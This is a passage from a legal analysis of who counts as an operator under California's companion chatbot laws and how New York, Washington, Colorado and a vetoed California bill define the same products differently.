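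The other group is the people who write characters. If Silas counts as a chatbot in its own right, the hobbyist, who might be 14 himself, arguably made it available when he pressed "publish". On that view, he would have to determine the age of everyone who talks to Silas or apply the child safeguards to them all. He can do neither, because the start-up controls the accounts and settings.

A court would probably avoid this result by finding that the hobbyist wrote a description and the start-up made the chatbot available. The chatbot is an AI "system" under the definition, and his paragraphs about a lighthouse are only an input to it. For the same reason, Meta is the obvious operator of the characters that users create on Instagram. The answer could change if the hobbyist had real control, for example by running Silas's memory on his own server, charging for access and deciding who may use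 it, because he would then look more like a second start-up than a user of the first.

The drafters probably left out "platform" as shorthand and did not mean to regulate hobbyists. Courts do usually presume that different words have different meanings, and the act that created Adam's Law kept "companion chatbot platform" when it amended section 22602 of SB 243. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also left out "platform" when they described SB 243's own definition. In their April analysis of SB 1119 and their later analysis of the sister bill AB 2023, they wrote that it covers a person who makes "a companion chatbot available". The Assembly privacy committee's staff printed both definitions in one document without remarking on the difference.

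### Custom versions of ChatGPT

Someone who makes a custom version of ChatGPT gives it a name and instructions, and sometimes adds files or connects it to an outside service. Other people then use it inside ChatGPT. If a teacher publishes a "study buddy" that also chats about friendships, OpenAI still provides the model, interface, accounts and safety settings. OpenAI is therefore an operator of the study buddy under both laws, even though the teacher wrote its instructions.

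The teacher is in much the same position as the hobbyist who wrote Silas, and she has an additional argument under the Digital Age Assurance Act. The Act's definition of an application store excludes services that distribute "extensions, plug-ins, add-ons" or other software that runs only within a host application. Its definition of an application also excludes components not offered to consumers as stand-alone programs through such a store. A custom version of ChatGPT seems to fall within both exclusions, so the teacher is not a "developer" under the Act and has no right to an age signal. OpenAI gets the signal for the ChatGPT app. If the teacher were an operator, Adam's Law would require her to determine ages without the law's main method for doing so.

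This isn't a complete defence, because the law has a fallback for operators who can't use the signal. A company that publishes a "wellbeing companion" inside ChatGPT, connects it to its own database of what users confide and advertises it to teenagers would be in a much worse position than the teacher. It controls the feature that sustains the relationship, and its advertising brings in the children. A prosecutor could plausibly treat the company and OpenAI as joint operators, and the company would be unwise to assume that OpenAI's safeguards cover what it does with the data.

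### Licensing a chatbot that the business cannot inspect

Many businesses will buy a finished chatbot instead of building one. Suppose a gym chain adds a vendor's "motivation coach" to its members' app. The coach remembers members, asks how they are feeling and will talk about a bad week, so it probably meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Under the common reading, the gym chain is an operator because it offers the coach to its members, some of whom are teenagers. The vendor may also be an operator if it hosts the conversations and manages the settings.

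*2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, warns that businesses in this position may have "limited visibility and control" over what the product can do. This is a serious difficulty under Adam's Law. The gym's risk assessment must summarise any evaluations of the listed harms, describe their methods and, if the gym relied entirely on public benchmarks, explain why it ran no tests of its own. When an audit is due, the auditor must have access to all documents reasonably necessary to do the work. But the vendor may hold most of this material and consider it secret.

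The statute lets an operator reuse an assessment done to comply with another law, but it has no similar provision for an assessment done by another company. The gym could probably still hire the vendor to do the assessment, as businesses do with other legal duties, as long as it covered the coach as the gym had set it up. A general report on the vendor's standard product might miss a feature that the gym had switched on.

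Orrick recommends reviewing vendor contracts so that they cover the new compliance work and assign liability, testing the crisis features with the vendor, and checking insurance. A vendor's promise to cover the gym's losses would not stop a prosecutor from suing the gym, and it would be worth little if the vendor went bankrupt.

Ignorance would be a partial defence at best. Public prosecutors can seek penalties only for negligent or intentional violations, so a gym could argue that it was not negligent if it had asked the right questions and received false answers, but it would have trouble arguing this if it had asked nothing. The provisions that let an injured child sue for actual damages don't mention negligence. If the vendor won't cooperate, the gym's safest choices are to use an accepted method of age determination to keep children from using the coach, or not to offer the coach.

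### Open-weight models

The start-up would still be the operator if it ran Silas on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The laboratory would be even less likely to count as an operator than if it rented the model out, because it could not withdraw the start-up's copy and might never learn that the start-up was using it.

The operator is harder to identify when people run a model themselves. Suppose a 16-year-old downloads the weights from one website and a free chat program from another, then writes her own companion on her laptop. The laboratory published only the weights, and the developer of the chat program supplied only the interface. The girl put them together, but it would be strange to say that she made a chatbot available to herself. On the most natural reading of Adam's Law, this companion has no operator.

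Once a minor has a model's files, the laboratory that released them can't impose a time limit or contact her parents, and she could remove any safeguard built into the software. This weakens the argument that the laboratory should be responsible because it foresaw that people would use the model as a companion. The case for responsibility would be stronger if the laboratory or anyone else published a complete companion app that worked after one click, because the publisher would be making a companion chatbot available in the ordinary sense, even if all the processing took place on the user's laptop.

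Neither California law exempts free or open-source software. By contrast, the amended Digital Age Assurance Act's definition of an "operating system provider" excludes those who distribute software under licences that let recipients copy, modify and redistribute it. Newsom signed that exclusion on the same day as Adam's Law, so the Legislature knew how to protect open-source distributors. The author of the one-click app therefore could not rely on an open licence alone.

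Read literally, the definition could cover a father who sets up a chatbot on a home computer for his daughter. Adam's Law gives parents control over the default settings, so it would make little sense to regulate him like a company. A court would almost certainly refuse to treat him as an operator.

### Companies outside California

Whether the laws apply depends on where the user is. If the start-up moved to Texas or Singapore and kept its Californian users, it would still be an operator under both laws.

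The words "a user in the state" also seem to include visitors. AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, defined a child as someone under 18 "who resides in this state", according to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). Adam's Law has no residence requirement. A Nevada teenager on holiday in Los Angeles would therefore be covered, though her protection would arguably end when she went home. Switching a child's settings at the state line would make little sense, so some companies may apply the Californian settings everywhere.

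Even if a company is an operator, a California court can hear a case against it only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. That is easy to show for an app with many paying users there, but harder for a foreign hobbyist whose website a few Californians happened to find. If the court does have jurisdiction, a judgment may still be hard to collect from a small company abroad. Families and prosecutors will then have a reason to argue that an AI lab or app store in the United States is also an operator. Such a case could test the limits of "makes available" sooner than a case against a solvent start-up.

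### Public bodies

The California Chamber of Commerce argued in an April 2026 letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, that the definition "applies equally to public entities and all businesses". It was objecting to the March draft, which would have restricted the sale, sharing and use of all children's personal information. Under that draft, a county with a companion chatbot might have broken the law by sharing a child's records from an unrelated clinic. The final law applies those restrictions only to information gathered through the chatbot.

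The Chamber may be right about the definition's scope, but a county or school district could argue that it is not a "person". In 2006, the California Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. AB 1064 avoided this problem by listing "a person, partnership, corporation, business entity, or state or local government agency" in its definition of an operator. Bauer-Kahan wrote that bill and co-authored Adam's Law, so a county could argue that she and her colleagues knew how to include agencies and chose not to.

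That argument would also exclude corporations, because the same list names them separately from persons, and nobody thinks Adam's Law leaves out corporations. The college exclusion also weakens the county's case, as it does a school district's. A county health department that offers anxious teenagers a chatbot to confide in should therefore plan to comply. If a vendor runs the chatbot, the vendor will probably be an operator whether or not the department is one.

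### What the $500 million threshold changes

A company with under $500 million in yearly revenue is still an operator. Its audits are delayed until 2032, but all its other duties apply.

Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a bill on registering AI auditors, became law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that it became law on 9 September, so the second version should apply. That version omits the first version's rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 deals with auditors, but it gives smaller companies the same relief.

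The relief depends on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company can lose it before 2032. If the start-up's revenue passed $500 million in 2029, it would need an audit in 2030. The general deadline of 1 January 2029 would already have passed, and the law provides no grace period. A fast-growing start-up should therefore begin preparing before it reaches the threshold.

The text counts the revenue of "an operator" and doesn't mention parent companies, so a large company might try to put its chatbot in a small subsidiary. That could work if the subsidiary really ran the product, but a court might find that the parent also made it available, especially if the parent supplied the accounts and the brand. Likewise, if the laboratory counted as an operator of Silas, the start-up's exemption would not protect the laboratory, which would need an audit of a product it didn't design.

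American Innovators Network, a group that represents start-ups, opposed the June draft because its yearly risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. The final law replaces the yearly assessments with one before each substantial modification, so a start-up that overhauls its app three times a year could have to do more assessments than under the draft.

### Lawsuits so far

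No court appears to have decided who is an operator under SB 243, and Adam's Law is not yet in force. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), another law firm's note, describes a "serious litigation risk" for companies that deploy chatbots in California, because SB 243 lets injured users sue. Those users have a reason to sue both the laboratory and the app company and let the court decide which is responsible. A ruling in such a case would be only a partial guide to Adam's Law, because the defendants could argue about the word "platform".

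The best-known case involving more than one company in the chain is the Florida suit that Sewell Setzer III's mother brought against Character.AI's maker and Google after his death. It did not depend on either statute. In 2025, the judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage and let the case proceed on a product liability theory. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. The case has since settled, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

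In a November 2026 lawsuit, California's attorney general accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such claims don't require proof that the defendant is an operator, and Adam's Law leaves them available. A laboratory that successfully argued that it was not Silas's operator could still have to defend itself against a claim that its model was unsafe.

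## The same products under other definitions: New York, Washington, Colorado and a vetoed California bill

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). A company that offers the same chatbot nationwide has to test it against each state's definition, and the results differ. The differences also show how much a few words, such as "capable of" and "social needs", affect which products California's law covers.

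Three products are enough to bring this out:

- a general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, which discusses personal matters if the user raises them;
- a clothing retailer's service bot, which remembers past orders, offers a sentence of sympathy to a customer who says she is lonely, and returns to the subject of coats;
- a romantic companion app, whose character flirts, remembers the user's life and asks how the user is feeling.

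### New York's 2025 law: design and three behaviours

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before SB 243. It defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". In the copy at AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the system has to do this by three means:

- retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction and keep the user engaged;
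- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The list uses "and", so a system must have all three features to be covered. Eichen and Leong expect the second to be the main limit on the law's scope, because a chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted may fall outside it. They put Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island in the same group.

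ChatGPT has a memory and can keep up a personal conversation. It is less clear whether it asks unsolicited questions about emotions. Suppose a teenager writes that she has failed an exam, and the assistant explains her mistakes, then asks how she is coping. She raised the exam but not her feelings, so the question arguably goes beyond a direct response. If she had written that she felt terrible, the same question would be a natural reply to what she said.

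The word "designed" is a separate obstacle. In New York, some of OpenAI's best evidence would be its statement that it did not design ChatGPT to replace human company. The state's lawyers would answer with Altman's remark that ChatGPT can "act like a friend" and would ask for internal design documents.

New York also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. California's closest exclusion covers bots "used only" for listed purposes. There is a fair argument that a general assistant meets New York's "primarily" standard, but almost none that it meets California's "only" standard. On balance, ChatGPT seems more likely to fall outside New York's 2025 law, though a version that regularly checked on its users' moods could be covered.

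A definition that lists behaviours also shows companies how to avoid the law. A company with a romantic app could keep the app's flirting and memory, stop it from asking unsolicited questions about feelings, and argue that it no longer meets the definition. That change would make little difference under California's functional definition.

### New York's 2026 law: restricted features

New York's second law, S9051B, works quite differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the 2025 law in place.

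The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition contains nothing about relationships, social needs or even human-like replies. Almost every current chatbot fits it, so the label "companion" is misleading.

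The limits are in a list of twelve features that an operator may not provide to a user unless it has determined, by an accepted method, that the user is not a minor. The list includes encouragement of self-harm and sexually explicit output. It also includes:

- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, or has human emotions;
- claims to a personal or professional relationship with the user;
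- personal opinions and emotional appeals;
- flattery;
- unsolicited questions about the user's emotions;
- the use of personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.

Disputes under this law would be more about individual replies than about whether ChatGPT is a companion. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that". That could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. In another of the group's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what the child said earlier. Adam's Law avoids that result because its definition of persistent memory excludes information the chatbot needs to keep a child safe.

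S9051B's exemptions are also narrower than California's. A bot for customer service, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The retailer's bot loses the exemption if it can offer even a sentence of sympathy, and telling a 16-year-old "Great choice!" might then count as flattery. A business's internal tools are exempt without that condition.

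New York's definition has no exemption for video games or smart speakers. Fortnite's Darth Vader might fall outside California's law because few players would confide in him, but he would be a covered AI companion in New York. A character who talks as though he were alive also has the first feature in the list above. Epic would have to establish the ages of New York players before letting them talk to him.

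Opponents warned about this breadth. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addressed an earlier draft, asked legislators to let the 2025 law work and argued that minors would lose access to educational technology. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar argument about homework help and coding assistants, according to Brinsa. Both groups had an interest in a weaker law, but the text gives them some support, because a tutoring bot that calls itself the pupil's tutor is arguably claiming a professional relationship.

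### Washington: a relationship without social needs

Washington's HB 2225 is much closer to California's text. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Washington's definition as similar to California's, and most of the words are the same. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

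Washington's drafters left out the capability of meeting "a user's social needs" and moved the word "including" so that it introduces only anthropomorphic features. So the ability to sustain a relationship is plainly a requirement in Washington. An assistant that has no memory for any user is therefore probably outside Washington's law, while its status in California is unsettled.

Washington's definition leaves out social needs, which makes it broader for bots that remember people. In California, the social needs wording excludes a parcel tracker or a fractions tutor. In Washington, a friendly bot that recognises a returning customer is outside the core definition only if a court decides that this isn't a "relationship". IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, a commentary from a privacy professionals' association, warns that a company building brand loyalty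 through a chatbot "may easily stray" into the companion category.

Washington deals with this mainly through its exclusion for business bots. The exclusion lists the same five uses as California's, also with the words "used only", but adds the condition that the bot "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and generate outputs" likely to elicit an emotional response. Eichen and Leong write "and/or", which leaves open whether a bot loses the exclusion by doing either of these things or only by doing both.

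"Both" is the better reading. The exclusion for smart speakers, two paragraphs later, uses "or" in the same place, which suggests that the drafters knew the difference. The "either" reading would also make the business exclusion nearly redundant, since a bot that can't sustain a relationship never met the core definition. Under the "both" reading, the retailer's bot stays outside the law even if it remembers customers, as long as it doesn't also stir their emotions. If the retailer let the bot ask what was wrong and return to the subject the next week, it would lose the exclusion under both readings. California's text leads to a similar result, but only after an argument about what "used only" means.

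Washington's law also has an exclusion that California's lacks, for narrowly tailored educational tools that support "specific, curriculum-aligned learning objectives" and offer no open-ended companionship. This would cover a maths tutor that sticks to maths, but not a general assistant with a school login.

Summaries of Washington's exclusions, like those of California's, need careful reading. Hunton lists "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products, which a reader could take to include ChatGPT. That exclusion covers only a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice assistant and neither sustains a relationship nor stirs emotions. Washington's law probably covers a general assistant with memory, and more clearly than California's does, because Washington doesn't require proof that the assistant can meet a social need.

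### Colorado: any public chatbot, with many exceptions

The core definition in Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act covers an AI system that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through adaptive text, images or sound, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The definition has no companionship test. The governor signed the act on 29 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

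A company could argue that its general assistant primarily answers questions or writes documents, and that conversation is only how it does so. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, since people use the whole product through conversation. Eichen and Leong treat Colorado's definition as the broadest of three state approaches, and they group Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska with Colorado.

But the exceptions take a good deal back. The House version of 20 April, in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), listed eleven. Several would change the result for products that are difficult to classify in California:

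- A bot "primarily designed" for shopping, orders, returns or customer service was outside, with no condition about emotional conversation.
- A bot on a narrow topic was outside if it could not produce sexually explicit output or keep up a dialogue on suicide or self-harm.
- A video game character was outside if it "does not maintain" dialogue unrelated to the game, which is easier to satisfy than California's "cannot".
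- A narrow educational tool was outside if its maker had not designed it to simulate emotional companionship.

In May a Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which added a twelfth exception, for features inside other apps. It covered only features that were not designed to simulate companionship and were not part of a social media platform. The assistant in a document editor might have qualified, but Meta AI on Instagram would not have. The exception was partly circular, because it also required that the feature not be a "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term being defined. The Senate passed further amendments on the floor, so a company relying on any of these exceptions would need to check the wording in the signed act.

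Colorado's core definition is broad, but if the shopping exception survived in roughly its April form, Colorado treats even a retailer's chatty bot more leniently than California does. A bot that spends half an hour discussing a customer's loneliness may no longer be "used only" for customer service, as California's exception requires, but the retailer may still have designed it primarily for that purpose, which would be enough in Colorado.

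Colorado's attorney general has also proposed to explain the terms in advance, which no California official has done. The draft rules, published on 11 August 2026 as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would treat a chatbot as accessible to the general public even if users have to sign up or pay. They would not treat an internal tool for a company's workforce that way, provided that it sits behind a login and does not face consumers. The result for the accounting firm with a 17-year-old intern would therefore be the same in Colorado as under Adam's Law, but because of the product definition rather than the definition of an operator.

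The draft also defines a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses" and may run across several threads or chatbot profiles. This definition governs the timing of reminders rather than which products the law covers, but it addresses where one interaction ends and the next begins, which neither California law does. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a deadline of 23 September for a revised draft and accepted comments until at least 26 October, so the final rules may differ.

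### AB 1064 and Newsom's veto

California came close to adopting a list like New York's. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 had a definition similar to SB 243's when CCIA criticised it in August 2025. The September version, which reached Newsom, covered generative AI systems that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by retaining information, asking unsolicited emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It omitted New York's reference to what the system was designed to do, so coverage would have depended more on how the chatbot behaved than on what its maker intended.

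AB 1064's main duty was much stricter than anything in New York's 2025 law. It would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of a list of harms, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against similar behaviour, but under AB 1064 such measures would not have been enough if the harm remained foreseeable, as it usually does with a large language model. Game developers face the same difficulty with the word "cannot" in section 22601.

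Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243. He supported its aim in his veto message, but wrote that its restrictions on conversational AI were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He also thought adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely.

The bill's duty supports Newsom's reason for the veto better than its definition does. Companies might well have shut out children instead of trying to prove that a chatbot could never flatter them into a bad decision. But the bill's definition was probably narrower than the one he signed into law the same day, and an assistant that never asked unsolicited questions about feelings could have remained available to children. Newsom must have either read the definition broadly or doubted that companies would take the risk.

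Connecticut has since adopted a similar method. Its law takes effect in January 2027 and, according to Tobey and colleagues, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Companies' response there will be the first real test of Newsom's prediction.

### Three products under six texts

New York's two laws need separate rows because they give opposite answers for general assistants.

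| Law or bill | General assistant with memory | Retailer's service bot | Romantic companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243 and Adam's Law | Very probably covered | Probably not | Covered |
| New York, 2025 | Unclear, leaning towards not covered | Not covered | Covered if it asks unsolicited emotional questions |
| New York, S9051B | Covered | Covered, unless it is unable to leave its subject | Covered |
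| Washington, HB 2225 | Probably covered | Probably not | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 | Almost certainly covered | Probably not, if the April exception survived | Covered |
| California, AB 1064 (vetoed) | Unclear, depending on its questions about feelings | Not covered | Covered if it asks unsolicited emotional questions |

The romantic app is easy to classify under almost every definition, and the definitions differ mostly on the assistant. Whether the retailer's bot is covered depends mostly on the exclusions. If it started asking a customer about their loneliness every week, the California and Washington entries would change to "probably covered", while the Colorado entry might stay the same.

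### Who answers for the chatbot

The other texts also address some of the questions Adam's Law leaves open about who counts as an operator. Washington's definition includes anyone who "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot. "Controls access to" could cover a school district that creates its pupils' accounts, or a messaging company that hosts someone else's bot. New York's S9051B includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners of the business that provides the chatbot, which would make it harder for a large company to avoid responsibility by using a small subsidiary.

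Colorado's act covers a company that develops a chatbot and makes it publicly available, or that offers one to a consumer. The attorney general's draft would extend "makes publicly available" to supplying a third party "through sale, licensing, or other means". If a laboratory licensed a finished companion chatbot to a start-up, both could then be operators, though a laboratory that supplied only a model could argue that a model is not yet a conversational service. The April bill also protected app stores and search engines that merely provide access, whereas California courts would have to infer that protection.

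Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska expressly absolve a model's developer of responsibility when someone else builds a non-compliant product on the model, according to Eichen and Leong. Connecticut does so to the extent that the developer does not determine the chatbot's use, interface or deployment. Adam's Law has no express protection of this kind, but it can probably be interpreted to reach the same result in most cases.

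### The request for New York's definition

AB 1988 would have required a chatbot to stop replying after a user's second serious expression of intent to harm themselves or others within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill took its product definition from SB 243. In April 2026 the California Broadband & Video Association, a trade group, told legislators that this definition was too broad and recommended New York's, which it said "more clearly distinguishes" systems that simulate emotional relationships from general-purpose tools (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026).

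The association's proposed wording differed slightly from New York's. It kept the three behaviours but covered software "designed, marketed, or optimized" to simulate a relationship. "Optimized" could matter a good deal, because a company that never set out to build a friend might still train its assistant on signals that reward whatever keeps people talking. The association may have added the word as a concession, but it would have given plaintiffs a new argument against the assistants the association wanted to protect.

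Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had used New York's three behaviours in AB 1064 and later co-authored Adam's Law. She and her colleagues therefore knew about the alternative, but Adam's Law still uses SB 243's definition. This is only modest evidence that the choice was deliberate, because the request concerned another bill.

(The same analysis contains a useful remark about operators. Its staff wrote that SB 243 covers only platforms on which "multiple chatbots" are available. This supports the argument that SB 243 does not reach someone who runs a single bot.)

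### What each method costs

New York's 2025 definition excludes ordinary tools but may miss the products that have caused the most alarm. The AB 1988 analysis lists eighteen cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm or violence, and twelve of them involve ChatGPT and one involves Gemini. Far more people use general assistants than companion apps, so the list doesn't show that the assistants are more dangerous, and some of the cases concern help with planning an attack and have little to do with companionship. But a California law limited to products designed as companions might not have covered the chatbot that Adam Raine used, and his family would have had to prove what OpenAI intended.

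Colorado's core definition and New York's S9051B avoid that gap but also cover harmless tools. How much this matters depends on what the law requires. Telling an adult that he is talking to software costs a company very little. Colorado's duties towards minors cost more, and Eichen and Leong note that each output in breach is a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty. S9051B is harsher, combining a very wide definition with strict limits on ordinary behaviour and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

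California's wording avoids both extremes better than the alternatives, but it leaves more for a court to decide because a product test can't measure a social need. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar criticism of a draft of HB 2225 and called for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements based on concrete product features". New York's three behaviours come nearer to that standard, which is also why a company could design around them. The uncertainty matters more under Adam's Law than under SB 243, because a company that wrongly assumes its product isn't covered would now miss requirements for risk assessments, time limits and audits as well as a notice.

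Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets private plaintiffs sue under the state's consumer protection act. A Washington court could therefore have to decide what it means to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" before any California court does. Its ruling would not bind California judges, but both statutes use the same phrase, so lawyers on both sides of a California case would cite it.
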